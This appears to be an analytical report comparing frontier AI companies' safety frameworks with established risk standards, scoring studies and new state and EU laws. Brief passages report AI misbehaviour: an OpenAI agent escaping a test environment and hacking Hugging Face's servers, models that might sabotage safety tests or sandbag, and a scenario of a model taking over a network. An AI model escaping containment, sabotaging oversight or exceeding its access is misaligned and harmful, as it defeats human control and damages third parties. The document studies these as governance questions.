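|---|---|---|
| Organizing the work | Separating managers from those who oversee them; providing resources | Reporting incidents and breaches; outside testing |
| Setting criteria | Defining risk by likelihood and severity; justifying the limit | Thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities |
| Identifying risks | Searching widely; admitting what nobody knows | Concentrating on catastrophic harm |
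| Analyzing risks | Combining several methods; estimating the level of risk | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones; testing with added tools |
| Deciding what to do | Judging risk before and after safeguards; recording the decision | Consequences fixed in advance, such as "do not release" |
| Reducing risks | Justifying safeguards; assessing residual risk | Safeguards made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release |

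The widest gap is in the criteria. Aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. The frameworks mostly describe a scenario to avoid without setting a maximum acceptable probability. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether two thresholds with the same number, such as Anthropic's fourth level for weapons and its fourth for AI research, represent equal risk. They found Anthropic among the most open about its reasoning because it explained that it loosely modeled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. That explains the form of the scale better than where its thresholds are set.

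The frameworks also begin with a list of dangers, while the standards describe how to look for them. OpenAI included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria keep the list short, which is useful because a company can't run months of tests on everything. They could also exclude a serious danger that nobody has learned to measure, or one that builds up slowly. Meta used similar criteria but did not require a risk to be measurable.

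One established technique for finding risks is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). For each part of a system, people state what it is supposed to do, then use guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to imagine how it could deviate. A biology filter, for example, might be intended to screen every conversation. With "no", people would ask which conversations it might not screen at all, and with "less", whether it could screen only part of a long one. Anthropic's contractor gap was a simple case of "no". It is easy to spot in hindsight, but in an exercise like this someone would at least have had to consider the question. Ziosi and colleagues caution in *Open Problems* that such methods suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behavior, which is a reason to use them more on the filter and the staff procedures around a model than on the model itself.

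Frontier developers' frameworks are better than the general standards at setting triggers for closer assessment, which the standards rarely include. Microsoft first tests for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper assessment if it finds them. Anthropic and Meta compare a new model with other models to decide how much testing it needs. The medical device standard ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences could affect the danger. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether frontier developers examine differences this way before reusing an assessment. The company in the invented case could easily skip this step and reuse last year's biology assessment for a model that can now operate laboratory software.

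The comparison used frameworks from 2025, and some of its criticisms are out of date. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports now estimate the remaining risk. But a company also has to set a limit by deciding what estimate would be too high.

### Problems that better compliance would not solve

A developer could try to combine the strengths of both, as the 2025 comparison recommends. The 2026 *Open Problems* paper helps in estimating how much this would solve. Ziosi and colleagues list 24 open problems in risk analysis, acceptance and mitigation. They attribute 11 to a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, seven to a lack of scientific or technical consensus, and six to shortcomings in how organizations apply what is already agreed. By this count, following the existing standards more faithfully would address only about a quarter of the problems, though this is a rough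 estimate because it treats them all as equally important.

Adding up risks is one case of poor fit. Frameworks usually judge each danger separately. Suppose a company accepts a 1% annual chance of catastrophe from each of five independent dangers. Its total annual risk could be 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5), which it may never have considered accepting. Older industries have methods for combining risks, including a principle that lets a company accept one higher risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. The company in this example could use that principle to argue that better protection against cyberattacks makes up for a higher chance of a pandemic. Many people would reject that trade. Ziosi and colleagues also find little research on whether such methods work for frontier AI.

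Safety margins are more a matter of application. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to leave a margin when they compare a risk with their limit, to allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that attackers get around. If a company's threshold is a score of 60, and better tools might later add 10 points, it should act at 50. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. A margin would make the invented company's decision easier, because a model just below the threshold would already need the stronger safeguards. The company could put them in place before the specialists settled their argument.

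Guide 51 ranks three ways of reducing risk by how reliable they tend to be. Designing the danger out comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For a model that might help with pathogens, these could be, in order, training data without dangerous virology, a filter on its answers, and a ban in the terms of use.

The evidence on reducing danger through design is more encouraging for frontier risks than for some current ones. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging research in which filtering the training data reliably kept models from learning complex scientific subjects, but did not work for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering is still costly and error-prone, and it has to happen before training, so it is too late for the company with six weeks to launch. That company could try "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, but users who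 attack or retrain the model can often restore the knowledge.

Safeguards have a poor record against determined attackers. In a public competition, participants collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Monitoring helps only if someone responds to the alarm in time. A standard can require a company to check that its safeguards work, but there is little operating experience with frontier models to check them against.

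*Open Problems* also questions whether a safety case is the right way to justify a release. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies whose dangers they understood fairly well. A structured argument can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and it may make people too confident that none exists. The warning is fair, but it applies at least as much to a certificate, which a company can get without arguing that the model is safe.

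### Adapting the standards

Several groups have tried to make general guidance more specific. Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley wrote a profile that applies the NIST framework to general-purpose models, and published version 1.1 in 2025. The profile keeps NIST's structure and adds advice on dangers such as help with weapons. Where NIST asks an organization to determine its risk tolerance, the profile recommends thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. This is more useful to a company that wants to act responsibly, but both the profile and the NIST framework are voluntary.

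The EU's Code of Practice goes further in turning risk management terms into specific duties. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires risk models, outside assessors under certain conditions, monitoring after release and written reasons for going ahead. It lets developers express the risk itself as a probability, a range of financial damage or a word such as "moderate". A developer that chose "moderate" would avoid false precision, but outsiders would find it hard to compare its judgment with a competitor's.

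International standards are slow to change. Ziosi and colleagues report that ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to 12. On ISO's schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for review around the end of 2028. Between its publication in December 2023 and AISI's test in December 2026, models went from needing considerable help with simple hacking tasks to taking over a hardened network alone. A standard that fixed test scores or safeguards in 2023 would now be badly out of date, which is a good reason to keep such details in documents that are easier to revise. That reason doesn't apply to the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours appears in guidance from 1988, and aircraft have changed a great deal since.

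## How much existing compliance practice do frontier safety frameworks reuse?

International standards change slowly, so frontier developers have written their own rules in frontier safety frameworks. They borrowed much of the material on security, responsibilities and record-keeping from existing compliance processes, but they had to invent most of the rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Many companies also leave out practices that would be easy to copy, such as internal audits and a senior officer in charge of risk.

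METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and identified nine elements that they tend to share: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of model capabilities, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and updates to the policy. Security, accountability and updates have close equivalents in ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Safeguards are only partly new, because a company that already filters abusive messages can use some of the same tools to filter questions about pathogens. Thresholds, elicitation and promises to halt development have little precedent in AI compliance. Canada's impact assessment, for example, can delay a system's use but has never been a reason to stop its training.

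### Frontier checks added to an existing program

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company extending a program it already had. Its Responsible AI Standard sets requirements for evaluating AI systems and reducing their risks. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says it has also defined certain risks of highly capable models that "warrant additional governance steps". Frontier models also remain under the general program, according to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* organizes this work under NIST's four headings and lists a new program for frontier capabilities under one of them, "map". The work also includes a central review before release.

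If a new model gave biased hiring advice and could also provide detailed information about virology, one review under an arrangement like Microsoft's could consider both problems, and the same managers could delay the launch for either. This is an advantage over a separate safety team, whose warnings have to reach whoever controls the schedule. But the reviewers may know far more about bias than about virology, and may not recognize which finding matters more.

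Microsoft's current *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also resembles a management system. Microsoft describes it as a set of processes to which the best evaluations can be applied as they mature. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to rewrite the policy whenever testing improves, but more is left to decide later.

Cohere's framework stays closest to current risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Cohere explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves. Cohere's reason is that studies of how likely these dangers are remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". When the danger is a rare catastrophe, a lack of good studies is a reason for caution, whereas waiting for good measurements makes sense for a hiring tool. The policy would be easier to defend for a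 company well behind the frontier, since other developers would encounter the dangers first.

It is less clear how much Amazon and NVIDIA reuse existing practice. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon suggests its red-teaming may turn up new risks, and that NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Both companies are extending an existing practice to frontier models, but neither describes a deliberate search for new kinds of danger. METR notes that NVIDIA, like Cohere, emphasizes risks specific to the field in which people use a model, as the older impact assessments do. This is some evidence that the frameworks are add-ons to existing programs, but it is much weaker than Microsoft's own description of its program.

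### New policies with borrowed parts

Google and Anthropic wrote their policies specifically for frontier risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) "complements" the company's existing responsibility practices, which still cover other risks. The framework centers on capability thresholds that Google calls Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each one by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that could appear earlier.

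The process around these levels is much more traditional. It has five steps, which a risk manager at a bank or a power station would recognize. Take a model that is getting better at planning work with pathogens:

1. In risk identification, Google chooses the dangers to study. It has settled on four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment.
2. In inherent risk assessment, it estimates the danger without safeguards. Testers run "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to warn them if the model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
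3. In risk mitigation, staff respond to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level. They may then tighten security around the weights or add safeguards to the product.
4. In residual risk assessment, they test how well those measures work. For a model that has reached a critical level, they also need a safety case.
5. In the risk acceptance determination, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

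Google borrowed the last step without specifying a maximum probability of harm, the limit that makes the step work in older industries. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure themselves against competitors could all lower their standards together. Current-risk compliance is stricter here, because a vendor can't answer a discrimination claim by showing that a rival's hiring tool is worse.

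Google has a new method for judging the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, it has to assume that attackers may work harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge that danger partly by how much AI speeds up its own work. No older process offers a precedent, because the company is both the tester and the most likely source of the harm.

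Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows a similar pattern. The July 2026 version has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The section on misaligned AI, which has no equivalent in older compliance processes, covers models that AI companies rely on heavily in their own work and that might sabotage safety tests or the training of their successors.

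The security measures are much more familiar. In October 2024, Anthropic outlined 17 groups of controls for more dangerous models, including software updates, secure purchasing of laptops, central logs, and a risk council that would follow an approach "aligned with ISO 27001". Only four of the 17 mention model weights. One of those four is to plant fake weights that trigger an alarm when someone accesses them. A frontier developer needs the other 13 too, because a spy can get in through an unpatched laptop. But the current policy also sets a goal that ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't. For its more serious thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights at roughly level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, which grades security by the attackers it can stop. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that level alone.

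Anthropic's governance rules also borrow heavily from ordinary compliance. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so, like an ISO audit, it could miss a case where Anthropic followed every procedure but still misjudged a model.

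An earlier example of this kind of check is Anthropic's 2024 internal review, which found that the company had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The review also found that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The second problem was far more important, because without a margin a model could cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic extended the deadline to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing, and noted in the new policy that its methods couldn't give confident predictions about the margin. Both changes were defensible, but they adjusted the policy to fit Anthropic's existing practice.

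Developers revise these policies much more often than ISO revises its standards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic has published nine since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new capabilities, but it also makes it easier to weaken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. They recommend keeping a log that explains each change, as Anthropic already does.

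### One policy for decisions, another for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frontier documents. One is the company's own policy for managing the most severe risks, and the other explains how the company meets its legal duties.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same name as Microsoft's document. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one required under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document applies the relevant parts of that older framework to particular legal duties.

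In the legal document, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, which doesn't commit it to following either. It ties itself more firmly to security standards, aligning its security program with ISO/IEC 27001 and three related standards and having auditors test the program for SOC 2 reports. OpenAI also states that the program protects model weights, which was unclear from its list of certified products. It describes encryption, approval by more than one person and monitoring of staff, but doesn't specify how capable a thief these measures should stop.

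Most of the technical content comes from the Preparedness Framework. For example, the top cyber tier uses the same two tests as that policy's "Critical" threshold. The document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment. Ten weeks later, OpenAI was still using the older policy for its main decisions. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra "under our Preparedness Framework".

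Anthropic made a similar split earlier, in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. Anthropic says in the voluntary policy that it wants that document to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than cover every legal obligation.

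The two companies' documents cover different risks, and the legal ones have the longer lists.

| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's legal document | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's legal document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not tracked | Named, with threat models still in development | No threshold | Covered |
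| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers | No threshold | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | One threshold | Not listed separately |
| Loss of control | Partly, through narrower dangers such as sandbagging | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold, for misaligned AI | Covered, along with sabotage |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Named, with no tiers | No threshold | Covered by July 2026 |

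The treatment of manipulation shows that a longer list of risks can mean little. The first version of the Preparedness Framework had a threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category because, it said, persuasion didn't meet the company's criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi did not find this convincing. An evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model called the argument for dropping it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a subject for research.

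A year later the category returned in the legal document, because the EU's Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. But OpenAI set no tiers for it, so there is no threshold that could delay a release, and it describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defense than testing beforehand. That is partly right, because an influence campaign depends on many accounts and messages that a test of the model won't reveal. However, monitoring can't inform the decision to release the model.

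Anthropic also seems to have added manipulation as a risk in its compliance framework for legal reasons. Its December 2025 announcement didn't mention manipulation, but Anthropic (2026) listed it by July 2026. The voluntary policy still has no threshold for it.

The more surprising gap in Anthropic's voluntary policy is that it has no threshold for cyberattacks. By July 2026, the company had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, giving it to selected partners to find flaws in their software. It also had a vetting program for security professionals and restricted the use of its models for risky cyber work. But without a threshold, outsiders couldn't tell in advance from the company's main policy what level of hacking ability would lead to restrictions, or what those restrictions would be.

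Part of the difference comes from what each document counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's legal document covers a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic's voluntary policy is about existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and its threshold for new weapons refers to harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. A company could therefore need separate documents for bad accidents and civilizational disasters, though it could also put both definitions in one document.

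Different people are also responsible for the documents. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the Frontier Governance Framework needs and oversees them, while the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary review major changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the voluntary policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

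The split also affects which promises the law can enforce. SB 53 allows fines for breaking a published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that puts its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy may face less legal risk for breaking them. Readers therefore need to know which document a promise comes from before relying on it.

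### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The best attempt to compare frameworks in detail is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in AI risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from the risk framework of Campos and colleagues. One criterion is whether a company defines the most risk it will accept for each danger, for example as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons.

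Stelling and colleagues gave a company 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for addressing it in part, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the results. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the judgment behind any score they question.

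The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best single company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
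| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The study reports these ceilings inconsistently. Its summary gives 28% for risk analysis and 51% overall, while its results section gives 39% and 54%. The 28% matches OpenAI's own score, so the summary probably used the highest score from any single company by mistake. The four parts count equally, so replacing 39% with 28% lowers the overall average from 54% to 51%.

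Some of the low scores reflect serious omissions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how a catastrophe might happen. One of Meta's describes a model that takes over a company's network by itself, even though the software is up to date and staff use multi-factor login. This scenario is detailed enough for a tester to build a simulation from it. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

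### Is governance easier to borrow than risk analysis?

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the ceiling on governance is high because companies can copy ways of organizing risk management from other industries, whereas they may have to wait for researchers to develop methods for analyzing frontier risks. Much of the evidence so far fits this explanation. Google's five steps and Anthropic's outside review are old ideas that needed little adaptation, while the meaning of a biology score is still disputed.

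But the median scores don't show companies doing much of this borrowing. The typical governance score was 20%, about the same as for the other parts, although good examples were available. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, though neither practice requires any advance in AI research.

Precedents also exist for some of the weakest areas outside governance. Engineers have long used structured exercises such as HAZOP to search for unexpected failures, yet companies scored almost nothing on finding unknown risks. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for catastrophic failures, and a frontier developer could do the same, even if it couldn't yet prove that its models stayed below that maximum. Even the highest scores on risk analysis are therefore low partly because the science is difficult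 and partly because companies are reluctant to commit to a number.

The governance criteria may also be easier to satisfy in writing. A company can earn points by naming a risk officer in one sentence, whereas convincingly linking a test score to a probability of disaster could take years. G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% on governance, more than OpenAI, after SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The score supports their view that companies can adopt good governance provisions quickly with advice, but it doesn't show how well the provisions work.

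Google, by contrast, scored only 12% on governance, even though its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates require assigned responsibilities and internal audits for the products they cover. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so routines that a company described elsewhere did not count. This is a fair way to assess what a company has promised about frontier models, but it makes the study a poor measure of how much existing practice the company uses. Microsoft, whose frontier checks depend on a larger program, could lose points for the same reason.

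Scores can also be too generous, because the study gave companies credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality or whether they kept it. A company could set a threshold far too high and still score well on that criterion. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

The scores also depend on the criteria, which come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and favor plans for severe accidents, stolen weights and models that escape control. A company that mainly protects business customers from discrimination or insecure code would score poorly however well it did that job. Cohere's 8% is therefore a low mark for catastrophe planning rather than for compliance in general. Because the criteria resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice, a framework written to satisfy the Code would probably score higher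 even if the company's behavior didn't change. OpenAI's newer document already mentions safety margins, written justifications, and estimates of probability and severity, all of which the study's criteria cover, but the document doesn't give the estimates.

### Later grades

The scores also predate the current policies. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance framework, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers evidence up to June 3. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

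For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The order is the same as in the earlier study, except that Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind there. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index took its four indicators for this area from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence. However, the experts assigned their own grades and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. A B- can't be converted into a percentage on SaferAI's scale, so we can't tell from the grades whether Anthropic's framework has improved.

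Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one. The Future of Life Institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. But DeepSeek, which is subject to the same regulation and also has no published framework, got an F, as did Mistral in France. The experts were evidently grading more than the text of a framework, so their grades are less precise than SaferAI's scores but depend less on good drafting.

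The reviewers found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". They also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause development. Several of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations concern practices that other industries have had for decades. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and accept independent audits, that Meta set up audits of its framework, and that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group. The last would be the hardest to adopt, because OpenAI's leaders would have to approve a limit on their own power.

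## Have legal duties turned frontier safety work into box-ticking?

Companies wrote the first frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York, Illinois and the EU now require them. These laws have increased what companies must report and made some of their promises enforceable. But the laws let companies decide most of what to promise, and in other fields that freedom has often turned compliance into paperwork. The disputes of 2026 don't establish that frontier safety work has become box-ticking. In the two clearest cases, OpenAI and Google interpreted their commitments in the way that required less of them. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise for reasons that had little to do with the law.

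### How box-ticking arises

The American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers dealt with this uncertainty by creating visible signs of good faith, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Some of these helped employees, but an employer could have all of them and go on hiring as before. Edelman later found that judges tended to accept such structures as evidence of compliance without looking closely at whether they worked, which meant that employers had helped to set the standard that courts applied to them.

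Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors often can't judge the quality of an organization's work directly, so they check its system for controlling quality. The organization then has a reason to improve whatever the auditors can see, which may not be what matters most.

Together, these accounts suggest that box-ticking is likely when a legal duty is vague, the company chooses its own measures, and inspectors check only that a procedure exists. Each condition can be sensible on its own, because a vague duty can still apply when technology changes, the company usually knows its product best, and a procedure is easier to inspect than a risk. But when all three are present, the easiest way to comply is to run a procedure whose results never affect the company's decisions. Box-ticking is harder to notice with frontier risks,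 because a developer with a useless process may go years without a catastrophe.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company would have acted on a worse test result, but they can look for signs.

| Sign of box-ticking | How to look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the company does could break the commitment | Try to describe a release that would violate it | The science is too immature for anything more precise |
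| Uncertainty reduces the company's duties | Find out what happens when a test is missing or inconclusive | The safeguard is useless unless the danger is real |
| The company interprets a rule only after seeing the result | Compare the dates | The original wording contained an honest mistake |
| Scores fall just on the convenient side of a limit | Compare several models' scores with the limit | The company improved the model until it met the limit |
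| No bad result has ever cost the company anything | Look for delays, restricted access or extra safeguards | There have been no bad results |

A single sign is weak evidence, and a costly decision doesn't always show that the formal process works. For example, Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, although no threshold in its main policy required this.

### New York City's hiring audits

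New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The law doesn't require an employer to change anything if the audit finds bias.

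For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audits and applicant notices, searching as a job applicant would. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't conclude that the rest had broken the law, since some may not have used automated hiring tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. They called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is lawful or a violation.

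Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a published audit that fails the four-fifths rule could help rejected applicants sue. An employer that expected a bad result might therefore save money by not publishing the audit.

The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the city had done little to look for violations. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, which isn't surprising because applicants who don't know a tool is being used can't complain about it.

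Most of the employers in the 2024 study had not produced the paperwork, so the problem with Local Law 144 was partly weak enforcement rather than empty compliance. The frontier laws should have less of this problem because they apply to few companies and define them mainly by computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially assists" a recruiter. But, like the city's law, the state laws don't specify what a company must do when a test goes badly.

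### What the laws require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the demanding duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they handle ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

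Developers of any size that pass the computing limit must also publish a report by the time they release a frontier model. It lists basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes any assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer can put this information in its system card. Every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

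A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. A missing report is easy to prove, but a breach of the framework is harder to prove if the framework is vague, and as Gluck points out, the law doesn't require any particular test.

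Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the strongest version of this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that a company could lawfully declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. But the company would have to do both in public, and few developers would want customers or a jury to read such a declaration.

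The lack of minimum standards in SB 53 was deliberate. The law replaced SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the version legislators passed because it required "reasonable" safety protocols. The governor signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in 2027 and lets the Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, so officials could make some vague duties more specific without a new law.

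Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template and adds an annual outside audit, stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and a ban on local AI regulation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether developers comply with their own policies (Fortune, 2026), so a weak policy could still pass. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. Disclosure offers less protection against frontier risks such as a pandemic, because people can't opt out of them the way investors can avoid a company's shares.

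In the EU, companies that choose to comply with the AI Act through the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter must assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must decide whether each risk is acceptable, and they may not go ahead if it isn't. That required response to a bad result makes the Code stricter than the state laws. But companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

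| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | The same, with a link to New York | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main documents | Public framework; public report at release | Largely the same | Framework and model report, both sent to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
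| What counts as a breach | Not publishing, not reporting, or not following one's own framework | Violating the Act's duties | Violating the AI Act; departing from the Code is not a breach in itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum fine is likely to have far less effect than the EU's. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, about 26 minutes of revenue would pay California's maximum fine. The EU's maximum would be about $600 million, which could influence a decision to release a model. The European Commission has had the power to impose such fines since August 2026.

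### California's case against OpenAI

The most prominent state action so far concerns an incident rather than a document. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena in September, and is also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

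The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the incident.

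The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, OpenAI gave investigators documents but little evidence. No court has ruled on these claims.

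Neither Boone nor Johnson reports a claim that OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking its framework. If the case rests on nuisance and deception, it won't establish how strictly a court would hold a company to its own safety policy. It might still matter more to OpenAI than a case under SB 53, because an order to change its practices or surrender profits could cost far more than $1 million.

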